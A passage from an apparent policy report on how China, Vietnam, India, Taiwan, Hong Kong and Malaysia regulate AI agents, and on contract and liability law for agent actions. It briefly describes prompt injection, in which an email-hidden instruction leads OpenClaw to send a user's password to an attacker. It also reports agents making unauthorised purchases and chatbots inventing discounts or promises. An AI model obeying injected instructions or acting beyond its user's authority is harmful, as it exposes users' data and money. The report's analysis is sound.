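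Agents make it harder to know which data a company is collecting. Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and working out where to click. If an employee asks such an agent to update one customer's address while another customer's medical details are open on the screen, the agent may capture those details and send them to the model's supplier. A company that checks only the agent's output would miss this because the details never appear there. Reed Smith calls this "silent collection" and advises companies to include it in their compliance reviews.

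Security law also requires companies to have an emergency plan, practise it, and report security incidents to regulators within four hours of detecting them. The deadlines are shorter for critical infrastructure and major data incidents. Companies must also promptly tell people whose data an incident may affect. These duties would apply if an attacker took over a company's coding agent and copied the company's customer database, even if the agent was never offered to the public.

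A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that directs the state to support innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500 notes that the article sets no detailed compliance obligations.

None of this settles who compensates someone like Mei. Reed Smith finds no clear answer in existing law, although the Hangzhou Internet Court has applied fault liability to a generative AI service's wrong answer. In another case, about false information from an AI search function, a court held that a platform cannot escape liability for defamation just because AI models make things up. That reasoning could help a claimant against a company that blames its agent for acting autonomously, but defamation is a different kind of harm from an unwanted purchase.

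### Warnings and bans on OpenClaw

Chinese authorities acted much faster on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that also worried Singapore's CSA. Soon after its release in November 2025, it became popular in China for tasks such as clearing an inbox or checking in for a flight.

Security experts worry because OpenClaw can read private data, take in content from strangers and send messages to the outside world. An instruction hidden in an email could therefore lead OpenClaw to find a password on the user's computer and send it to an attacker. According to Reed Smith, researchers disclosed nearly 100 vulnerabilities in major agent products in the first quarter of 2026. Some let attackers take over an agent once its user visited a malicious page.

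The first warnings were technical. NTD, a broadcaster strongly critical of the Chinese government, reports in *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* that China's industrial cybersecurity response team issued an advisory on 5 February. The national computer emergency team, which is under the CAC, followed in March. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) dates its warning to 10 March, while Digital Policy Alert dates its advisory to 12 March. The team was concerned that an attacker could gain control of the whole system because OpenClaw runs with high privileges and has weak default settings.

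On 11 March, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" for users. The advice was to install official updates, minimize the agent's exposure to the internet and give it only the permissions it needs, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the central bank separately warned about AI in finance.

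The authorities went further with organisations they control. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Some notices banned certain employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required approval first. Several organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The report relied on unnamed sources because the notices were private, and the industry ministry did not immediately reply to questions.

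These restrictions barred staff at state banks from installing OpenClaw products, but they were not a nationwide ban. At the time, Tencent, JD.com and other private companies were releasing their own OpenClaw products, and several local governments, including in Shenzhen, were offering millions of yuan in subsidies to businesses that built on OpenClaw.

That combination makes some sense, because a state bank holds far more sensitive data than a start-up's test system. But consumers got little more than advice. Anyone who gave OpenClaw access to their bank account had to understand the warning and configure the software themselves.

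The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, then drafted a practice guide for companies. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* reported that the draft covered both deploying and using such agents. Reed Smith considers it particularly relevant to "shadow agents", which employees install without permission. The firm advises companies to keep a register of approved agents, recording who is responsible for each and what it can access, and to scan their networks for unapproved ones. In July the committee's secretariat issued the practice guide on agents that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner later drew on. It is guidance, so a private company does not break a rule just by ignoring it.

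### Promotion and control together

The Chinese government wants far more agents in use. The "AI Plus" policy, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, in August 2025, set a target for adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Opinions are presented as a way to carry out that policy, and they list 19 areas where the government wants agents to spread.

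The agencies want agents to help in some areas where a mistake could be very serious, including credit approval, medical diagnosis, power-grid dispatch and the review of evidence in court. Several of these are likely to count as sensitive, so the same regulators may both promote an agent and decide whether to allow it. The agencies plan to start with easier uses and gradually move to harder ones. In principle, this lets them learn from small failures, much as GovTech did in Singapore.

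Local governments have adopted the targets as well. The Chongqing Municipal Government's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90% target for 2030 and aims for a safety governance system that is "basically" complete by then. Officials can measure adoption and report it each year, but it is much harder to say when a safety system is basically complete. If the two goals conflict, officials may well give the adoption target more attention.

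The newsletter Geopolitechs summarises the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Many American experts worry that an agent could escape human control and acquire money or computing power. According to the newsletter, many Chinese experts think these scenarios assume the agent has unlimited permissions. They argue that people can still cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access or shut it down.

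Hard limits like these are sensible, and IMDA recommends them too, but they protect people only while they stay in place. Mei's agent had a spending limit until the booking company switched it off to clear a queue. A government that wants rapid adoption may give companies more reasons to switch off such limits.

China also exerts control over who owns the technology. Just over two weeks before the agencies issued the Opinions, China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy interprets the decision as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive. In the Opinions, the agencies also ask open-source developers to make agents work with open-source chips and operating systems.

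The NDRC continued to promote AI at a press conference on 3 November. Its official Wang Ruomeng said the government would focus first on using AI for dangerous, dirty or exhausting work, such as mining and disaster relief, the business news outlet Yicai reported. He also promised more national centres for trying out AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare.

### New standards

Technical standards may turn parts of the Opinions into binding rules before any AI law does. China has mandatory national standards, which are legally binding in their field, and recommended ones, which regulators often use to judge whether a company complies with other rules. A mandatory standard for medical agents, for instance, could specify which decisions a doctor must make. Companies would have to meet that standard even though the Opinions are only policy.

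The standards published so far deal mainly with how agents connect. The market regulator and the national standards body have issued GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven technical documents on how agents identify themselves, describe what they can do and find one another. Legal 500 expects that companies will have to build permission management and decision records into their agents, above all in finance and healthcare. Such records would make it easier to find out what an agent did, but they would not determine who must pay for any harm.

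China also wants to influence standards abroad. On 24 November the market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular industries. The count includes all kinds of AI, so it does not measure China's influence on rules for agents.

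### Plans for an AI law

On the day the agencies issued the Opinions, the State Council published a legislative plan for 2026 that called for faster work on a comprehensive AI law. The national legislature had included AI legislation in its own plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 found no official draft. Scholars have written drafts of their own, including one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would create an AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Another, from the China University of Political Science and Law, would set out fuller rules on liability, the area where current law helps users of agents least.

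At the November press conference, Wang said the government would speed up work on a "foundational and comprehensive" AI law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. In National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), he said the government would also review its rules periodically and change those that no longer fit, give companies time to adapt to new requirements, and support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under official supervision with some room for error. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national AI law, and neither report mentioned a date for one.

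Wang also proposed that countries adopt shared safety standards and coordinate more closely on vulnerabilities, warnings and emergency responses. He said several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had helped respond to one of them, according to Sina Finance.

At home, the government plans to push developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Wang did not say whether this would be a legal duty or what would count as an incident. The existing four-hour deadline applies to security incidents, such as a hijacked agent. A broader duty could also cover an agent that repeatedly buys the wrong tickets without having been attacked. Regulators would then hear about the problem before many customers complained.

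## What have other Asian governments done about agents?

Vietnam already has a comprehensive AI law, while China is still planning one. Vietnam's law does not mention agents, but it puts more of the risk on companies that run them than any of the rules described so far. If a high-risk AI system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim, even if the deployer followed every rule. India has decided against a separate AI law for now. Taiwan has a short framework law, Hong Kong has guidance, and Malaysia has guidelines and is planning a law.

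### Vietnam: who has duties

Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Its description of an AI system easily includes agents. According to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI system can have "various levels of autonomy" and produce decisions that influence physical or digital environments.

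Under Vietnam's AI law, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their control for professional or commercial purposes. Conventus Law's *Companies Developing and Using AI in Vietnam* gives the examples of a bank that uses a foreign company's credit-scoring system and an online shop that adds another firm's chatbot to its customer service. The same bank would probably have no duties under South Korea's AI law. Vietnam's law also recognises "affected persons", such as a rejected loan applicant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must give these people general information about how the system works and its risks.

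Article 4 requires human oversight and "the capacity of human intervention over all decisions and actions" of AI systems. The word "capacity" suggests that people must be able to step in but need not approve every action. Like the user's "final say" in China, this power is little help once an agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. Nguyen Manh Hung, the science and technology minister, described the principle more narrowly, saying that humans must make the final decisions in matters important to society, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push with Tight State Control*.

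The law also prohibits disabling the human oversight and control mechanisms it provides for. This could matter to Mei's booking company, which switched off its agent's spending limit. If a purchase above the limit would have gone to an employee for approval, switching it off looks like a breach. If the limit would simply have blocked the purchase, the company could argue that it did not disable any human oversight.

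### Vietnam: which agents are high-risk

Providers must classify their systems before releasing them. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to life, health, rights or public interests. Medium-risk systems can mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. A deployer normally adopts the provider's classification, but if the deployer changes the system in a way that adds risk, the two must reclassify it.

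Vietnam's criteria for classifying an AI system's risk, set by a decree in force since 1 May, include how automated the system is and how well people can supervise its actions and intervene, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. Providers do not have to classify general-purpose models, but a company that builds one into its own product may raise that product's risk level. Vietnam's approach suits agents better than South Korea's computing threshold does.

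The government then published a list of 46 high-risk systems, which took effect on 15 August. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reported that 31 concern transport and only two concern banking. Both banking entries describe agents almost exactly. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, one covers AI that carries out high-value electronic transactions without a prior human check, and the other covers AI that decides on loans without independent approval from a credit officer. A surgical robot is on the list if it treats patients without medical staff confirming each relevant change of settings.

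The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins notes that many of the listed systems are high-risk only if there is no meaningful human review. A bank can therefore take its loan agent out of the category by adding a credit officer. As in South Korea, this could reward a bank for hiring someone who merely clicks "approve".

### Vietnam: who pays

The classification matters because of Article 29. If a company breaks the law and causes damage, it must pay compensation under ordinary civil law. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone managed and used it properly, the deployer must still compensate the victim. The deployer can then ask the provider, the developer or others to reimburse it, subject to their contracts.

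The deployer avoids liability only if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, or in cases of force majeure or emergency. If an attacker takes over the system, the attacker is liable, and the deployer or provider is jointly liable if it was at fault for letting the attacker in.

In Japan, a company that built and ran a sound process would have a good defence against a negligence claim. In Vietnam, a bank with an equally sound process would still have to pay if its high-risk agent sent a customer's savings to the wrong account. The customer would not have to work out whether the bank, the provider or the developer had been careless, which is a considerable advantage because those companies hold most of the evidence.

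The cost may fall heavily on local businesses. If a small Vietnamese lender accepts a foreign supplier's standard terms, those terms might exclude reimbursement. The law encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance but does not require it.

Rohit Kumar, who runs a company that helps businesses build compliant AI, told Tech Policy Press that Vietnam has fault-based liability. That fairly describes the rules for most AI systems, but not the rule for high-risk ones.

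Mei would gain little from the rule. Booking travel is not on the high-risk list, and the list's entry on electronic transactions concerns banking. She would have to rely on her contract and ordinary civil law, as she would in Japan.

### Vietnam: putting the law into practice

The law provides for administrative and criminal penalties but leaves the details of administrative sanctions to the government. It also requires companies to report serious incidents, including significant property damage. One overpriced ticket probably wouldn't qualify, but the same error across thousands of bookings might. A company that has lost control of a system must file a first report within 72 hours of confirming the incident, according to Viet An Law. For most other serious incidents, the deadline is five working days. A report does not count as an admission of fault, so companies have one less reason not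 to file one.

Systems already running before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Viet An Law says that companies with existing systems had to file a notice on an official portal by the end of June, but *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report in the government's online newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, says the ministry formally opened the portal on 28 August. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had already complained that rushed timelines left too little time to analyse the law.

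Compliance costs are a serious concern for a developing economy. The law promises small companies financial help with assessments, free self-assessment tools and access to a regulatory sandbox. It also lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, and requires outside certification only for systems that the prime minister puts on a separate list.

The government also wants rapid adoption. On the day the portal opened, it approved a strategy that aims for AI to contribute about 6% of GDP by 2030. The strategy also calls for all public officials to use AI every week and for data and AI to support 60% of executive decisions, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Chiến lược AI mới* (2026). Under the AI law, however, officials remain responsible for reviewing AI output. The decision that contains the high-risk list also states that using AI does not transfer or remove an authority's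 responsibility, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026). Officials who must use AI every week will need enough time to check its output, but the targets do not measure whether they have it.

### India: existing law first

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines are voluntary and contain no separate rules for agents. The ministry concluded that existing laws could deal with most risks and that India did not yet need a separate AI law. It preferred to amend particular laws where they proved inadequate.

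The guidelines propose "graded" liability, which would depend on the company's role in the supply chain, how risky the use is and whether the company took due care. The principle is sensible, but Mei would still not know whom to sue, because a developer, a provider and a deployer could each argue that its own share was small.

The guidelines also discuss online platforms, which Indian law largely shields from liability for what their users post. The ministry doubted that this protection should cover AI that generates or alters content, and wanted the law to clarify how it applies to systems that act autonomously. Mei's booking company might otherwise claim to be only a go-between for her and the airline, which would be a weak argument because its own agent chose the seat.

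Mei's best option in India would probably be a complaint under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. A consumer commission can order compensation for a "deficiency" in a service, which includes a negligent act that causes loss. She would not need a special rule on agents, but she would have to persuade the commission that buying a S$4,100 seat without asking her was a deficiency, and the box she ticked would count against her.

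A rejected loan applicant has less legal protection. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires a company to ensure that personal data is accurate and complete if it will use the data to make a decision about someone. The company remains responsible even if a supplier processes the data for it, and penalties can reach 2.5 billion rupees. But unlike South Korea's privacy law, the Act gives the applicant no right to refuse an automated decision. Most of its duties were also not due to start until 18 months after the government issued the implementing rules in November 2025.

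Financial regulators have been clearer and more specific than the national guidelines. Under a binding rule in force since February 2025, the securities regulator, SEBI, holds the firms it supervises solely responsible for the output of any AI tools they rely on, whether they built or bought them. A stockbroker whose agent makes a disastrous trade cannot avoid responsibility to SEBI by blaming the supplier.

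In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, recommended that financial firms have strict governance in place before they deploy AI that can act independently in financial decisions. This includes human oversight, especially for medium- and high-risk uses. The committee also suggested that supervisors be lenient about a firm's first mistake if the firm had good safeguards. Such leniency encourages firms to report errors, but it doesn't help customers who lose money. The recommendations bind banks only if the Reserve Bank turns them into rules.

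India's approach works best in sectors with an active regulator. Elsewhere, companies and customers must wait for courts to decide how laws written for human conduct apply to agents, and lawsuits in India can take many years.

### Taiwan: a law addressed to the government

Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the Act took effect in January 2026. It is binding, but most of its duties fall on the government, and it contains no penalties for companies. In these respects it resembles Japan's AI Promotion Act more than South Korea's law, which is also called the AI Basic Act.

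The Act has no separate provisions on agents, though its definition of AI refers to systems that can operate autonomously. Its principles include accountability and human autonomy, which means allowing for human oversight. The digital ministry is to develop a way of classifying risks, which regulators can use to write rules for their own sectors. For high-risk uses, the government must also clarify who is liable and set up remedies, compensation or insurance. Depending on how officials carry this out, Taiwan could end up with a rule as generous to victims as Vietnam's, or with very little protection for them.

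In the meantime, general law applies. Taiwan's Civil Code imposes fault liability, as Japan's does. Taiwan's Consumer Protection Act is more promising for consumers because it makes businesses liable for unsafe services as well as unsafe goods. A business that proves it was not negligent is still liable, though it can ask the court to reduce the damages. However, the rule covers dangers to life, health and property, and a court might not consider an agent booking an expensive flight to be such a danger.

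### Hong Kong: guidance on agents, firmer expectations for finance

Of these five governments, only Hong Kong has a main instrument specifically about agents, a leaflet its privacy commissioner published in August 2026. The leaflet is for general reference, but the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance behind it is binding. Whoever controls the use of personal data must comply with the ordinance, whether an employee or an agent handles the data. The commissioner can order an organisation to correct a breach, and disobeying the order is an offence.

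The commissioner's general AI framework, from June 2024, recommends more human involvement where the risk is higher. A person should keep control of high-risk decisions, while low-risk ones can be fully automated.

Banks and brokers in Hong Kong have less freedom. In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks that their boards and senior managers remain accountable for decisions driven by generative AI. It also said that while these tools are new, banks should keep a person in control of decisions when using them with customers. The Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on language models in November 2024. The commission treats using them for investment advice as high-risk and expects a person to check the output before it reaches the client. Both regulators wrote mainly about tools that produce text. Such a check is hard to apply to an agent that makes 50 small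 decisions before it produces anything to read.

Neither circular would help Mei, since a travel company is not a bank or a broker. But Hong Kong law normally requires a business that supplies a service to use reasonable care and skill, so she could argue that a careful travel company would have asked her first.

### Malaysia and the ASEAN guides

Malaysia's National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, from September 2024, are voluntary and do not deal separately with agents. They divide responsibilities among users, policymakers, and the companies that develop and supply AI. The government plans a binding AI governance law, and the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, set June 2026 as the target for a draft bill. Until parliament passes a law, a customer in Mei's position depends on her contract and on the Consumer Protection Act 1999, which guarantees reasonable care and skill in services.

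Malaysia and Vietnam both belong to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose Guide on AI Governance and Ethics dates from February 2024. The guide is voluntary. It describes three levels of human involvement and advises companies to choose among them according to how likely and how severe the harm would be:

- With a human in the loop, the AI makes recommendations and a person decides.
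- With a human over the loop, the AI works by itself while a person monitors it and can take over.
- With a human out of the loop, the AI decides without a person.

This scheme suits a system that makes one kind of decision, but an agent makes many kinds within a single task. Mei's agent could safely have searched for flights with nobody watching, but a person should have approved the payment. Companies can still use the three levels if they apply them to each action instead of to the whole agent, much as Tencent does with its coding agent.

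ASEAN expanded the guide in January 2025 to cover generative AI but did not add separate rules for agents. In August 2026, Vietnam's deputy prime minister urged ASEAN to develop principles for using AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026). He was speaking at a forum on using AI to make and apply laws, so the principles might not cover commercial agents in much detail. Singapore, which has the region's most detailed guidance on agents, will chair ASEAN in 2027.

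### Central banks

Compliance Week's *Asia-Pacific central banks weigh AI governance to safeguard financial stability* (2026) reported in August that central banks in the region have been considering AI governance as a way to protect financial stability. Protecting stability is different from protecting an individual customer. If many banks run agents on the same underlying model, the agents might react to bad news in the same way and sell the same assets at once. Each bank could oversee its own agent very well and still contribute to the fall in prices.

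Central banks have focused on the duties of individual firms. In February 2026, the State Bank of Vietnam published a draft circular that would require banks and e-wallet providers to tell customers in advance when AI deals with them directly, according to VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*. Bank Negara Malaysia published a discussion paper in August 2025 asking the industry for views on AI. Singapore's MAS has gone further with its final guidelines.

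### Types of rule

| Type of rule | Government | Does it address agents? | Who is responsible? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI law | Vietnam | Not by name, but the definition covers them | Providers and deployers; the deployer pays first for harm from high-risk systems | Yes |
| Framework AI law | Taiwan | Not separately | Mainly the government, which must clarify liability for high-risk uses | Yes, but without penalties for companies |
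| General guidelines and existing law | India | Not separately | Depends on the existing law; securities firms answer for the AI they use | The guidelines are voluntary; existing laws and SEBI's rule are binding |
| Guidance on agents and existing law | Hong Kong | Yes, in the privacy leaflet | Whoever controls the personal data; in banks, the board and senior managers | The leaflet is not; the privacy ordinance is |
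| General guidelines, with a law planned | Malaysia | Not separately | Users, policymakers, developers and suppliers share responsibility | The guidelines are voluntary; existing laws are binding |

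## Whose permission does an agent need, and who is bound by what it agrees?

Most of the rules described so far concern precautions and compensation for harm. Mei's S$4,100 ticket also raises a question of contract law, because the airline will say that somebody agreed to buy the seat. Usually, whoever uses software is responsible for the contracts it makes. This rule works well for ordinary purchases but is harder to apply when the software does something nobody foresaw.

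### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that can make contracts on behalf of a principal. A human travel agent has duties to her client, who is the principal, such as following instructions and staying within her authority. If she buys a ticket without authority, the client may be able to refuse it, and the airline can usually claim its loss from her.

An AI agent can do the same work, but it owes nobody any duties and has no money to pay the airline. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) treats automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality.

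Some lawyers would still borrow parts of agency law. Under apparent authority, a shop must honour a discount its sales assistant offers if customers could reasonably assume the assistant was allowed to offer it, even if the manager had privately forbidden it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on AI customer service, argues that courts should apply established agency principles to chatbots rather than wait for new statutes. That seems workable, because apparent authority depends mainly on what the shop led its customers to believe.

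### Attributing the act to the user

UNCITRAL finalised a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force unless a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the automated system did. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on who an action by the system is attributed to. If they have not agreed, it is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out.

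UNCITRAL suggests identifying that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. In Mei's case, the booking company deployed the agent and controlled its spending limit, while Mei was supposed to benefit. A court would probably attribute the purchase to the company.

The model law leaves agency law in place, so the court could then ask whether the company, which is a legal person, had Mei's authority to buy the seat for her. She is probably bound if the box she ticked covered any replacement flight. Otherwise the company exceeded its authority and may have to bear the cost itself.

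Attribution is weakest when software does something unforeseen. Under Article 7, attribution cannot be denied just because the outcome was unexpected, so a business generally bears the risk of its own software. Under Article 8, an optional exception, the other party cannot rely on the software's act if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it.

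Article 8 would not undo Mei's purchase, because the airline saw only a complete order and a valid card. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a February 2026 Reddit post about a shop whose chatbot made up an 80% discount for a customer, who placed an order worth more than £8,000. Article 8 might help that shop, because few customers would think a shop meant to offer such a discount through a chat window. But the shop would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the offer, which is harder now that chatbots are well known for making things up.

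Vietnam coordinated the UN resolution on the model law, according to VOV World's *Vietnamese-coordinated resolution on Model Law on Automated Contracting approved*, but that does not make the model law part of Vietnamese law. An older treaty, the 2005 Electronic Communications Convention, recognises contracts made by automated systems without human review. Singapore, the Philippines and Sri Lanka have joined it, while China and South Korea have signed but not ratified it, according to UNCITRAL's status table (2026). The treaty excludes consumer purchases such as Mei's.

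### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

The leading Asian case on unforeseen acts involved a much simpler program than an AI agent. B2C2, a trading firm, used software to buy and sell cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. The software based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders.

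In April 2017, Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, and its own trading program stopped placing new orders. By 19 April, so few orders were left that B2C2's software began to offer ether at about the fallback price. The shortage also caused Quoine's system to classify two customers as unable to cover the ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 10 bitcoin for each ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

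Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew, or should have known, that such trades could only be a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) rejected this by four votes to one. It held that two programs can form a contract even if neither side knows beforehand that there will be one or what its terms will be. It also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

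The majority also considered what B2C2 would have had to know if there had been a relevant mistake. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges looked at the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he did not. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and thought such trades unlikely. Quoine's terms also said that completed orders were irreversible, so reversing the trades broke its contract with B2C2.

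The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. The answer was fairly clear, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought a court should be able to set aside such trades if no innocent third party would suffer.

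The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the agent may respond differently to the same request, and nobody at the developer chose the fare it bought for Mei. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on mistake in Singapore contract law, discusses this problem for systems that operate without a person in the loop.

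The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal said that a court can consider what the programmer or the person running the program learned at any time before the contract was formed. This part of its reasoning may still be useful. Suppose a company sees from its logs that its sales agent often profits from customers' typing errors, and leaves it running for that reason. A customer could then rely on what the company knew, even if no programmer had planned for the agent to do this.

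Mance's test suits AI agents better because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the agent's behaviour. But it makes trading less certain, since a court could undo a deal that both programs had completed as designed.

### When a chatbot makes a promise

The Hangzhou Internet Court has ruled on a promise that a chatbot invented. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the app repeated that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it information from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

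The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Song and Wu (2026), in a report for the *People's Court Daily*, give the court's four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- AI is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
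- The company had not used the model to set or communicate an intention of its own.
- Social attitudes and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

Only the point about legal personality applies to every AI system. The other points depend on how a company uses its AI, and would be much weaker for a company that installs an agent to sell tickets. Such a company uses the agent to communicate its intentions, and its customers reasonably expect it to honour the sale. Mei's booking company would therefore get little help from the ruling if it tried to disown its agent's purchases.

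Liang also claimed that the wrong information had harmed him. The court found that the company had taken reasonable care, because it prominently warned that answers might be wrong and used common techniques to improve accuracy. Liang had no evidence of a loss, and the court did not believe that the error had affected his application.

In Canada, a customer won a similar argument against an airline. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the site said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and was refused.

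In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The member also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

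Although the outcomes differed, both rulings depended on whether the company had been careful. The tribunal awarded Moffatt damages for negligent misrepresentation rather than holding Air Canada to a contract at the reduced fare. Moffatt had relied on a seller's answer about its own fares and could prove the resulting loss, whereas Liang had asked a general-purpose app about a university its company didn't run and could prove no loss. Japan's economy ministry takes a similar approach in its example of the agent that gave a wrong answer about a subsidy.

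Courts disagree more about how far a warning protects a company. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that another German court, in Hamm, ruled against a medical practice whose chatbot had misinformed consumers, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

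### When the user says yes and the platform says no

An agent that follows its user's instructions may still need permission from the website or app it uses. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps, so it could compare prices or send messages without those companies' cooperation.

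Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out. Tencent said that it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security measures. ByteDance turned off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps and some games. It did so before any court could consider whether a user's consent was enough.

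A similar dispute did reach a court in the United States. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent works for the user and should have the same access as the user.

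On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that the agent had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month, which let the agent continue. Neither decision was a final ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law.

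Platforms have a good security argument for refusing some agents. An app that cannot tell an agent from its user may also struggle to tell a helpful agent from one that a fraudster controls. But platforms also have a commercial motive, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product skips the advertisements, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant. Requiring agents to identify themselves would address much of the security concern. It would also make them easier to block, so it would help users only if platforms were required to have a good reason for refusing an agent.

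China's policy on agents divides decisions between the user and the agent, but this does not settle what a platform must allow. It is also unclear what happens when an agent that a platform has banned makes a purchase there. The platform might close the user's account, but that would not necessarily cancel a sale that an independent seller on the platform has already accepted.

### When two agents make a deal

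The law can easily recognise a contract between two agents. The Ohio statute in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, for example, lets electronic agents form one "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. It is harder to decide what should happen when one agent makes an obvious mistake.

Suppose the customer who received the 80% discount had used an AI agent to shop. A person would probably have suspected an error, but the agent may have accepted the best price it found. Under Article 8 of the model law, the shop would have to show that the customer knew or should have known that the discount was unexpected, yet the customer never saw it. A court applying the majority's test in Quoine would ask what the agent's programmer knew, but the programmer had never heard of the shop. Under Mance's test, the court could at least ask what the customer would have thought on seeing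 the offer.

UNCITRAL considered a general rule for determining a person's state of mind when software acts for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. UNCITRAL decided to leave the matter to judges.

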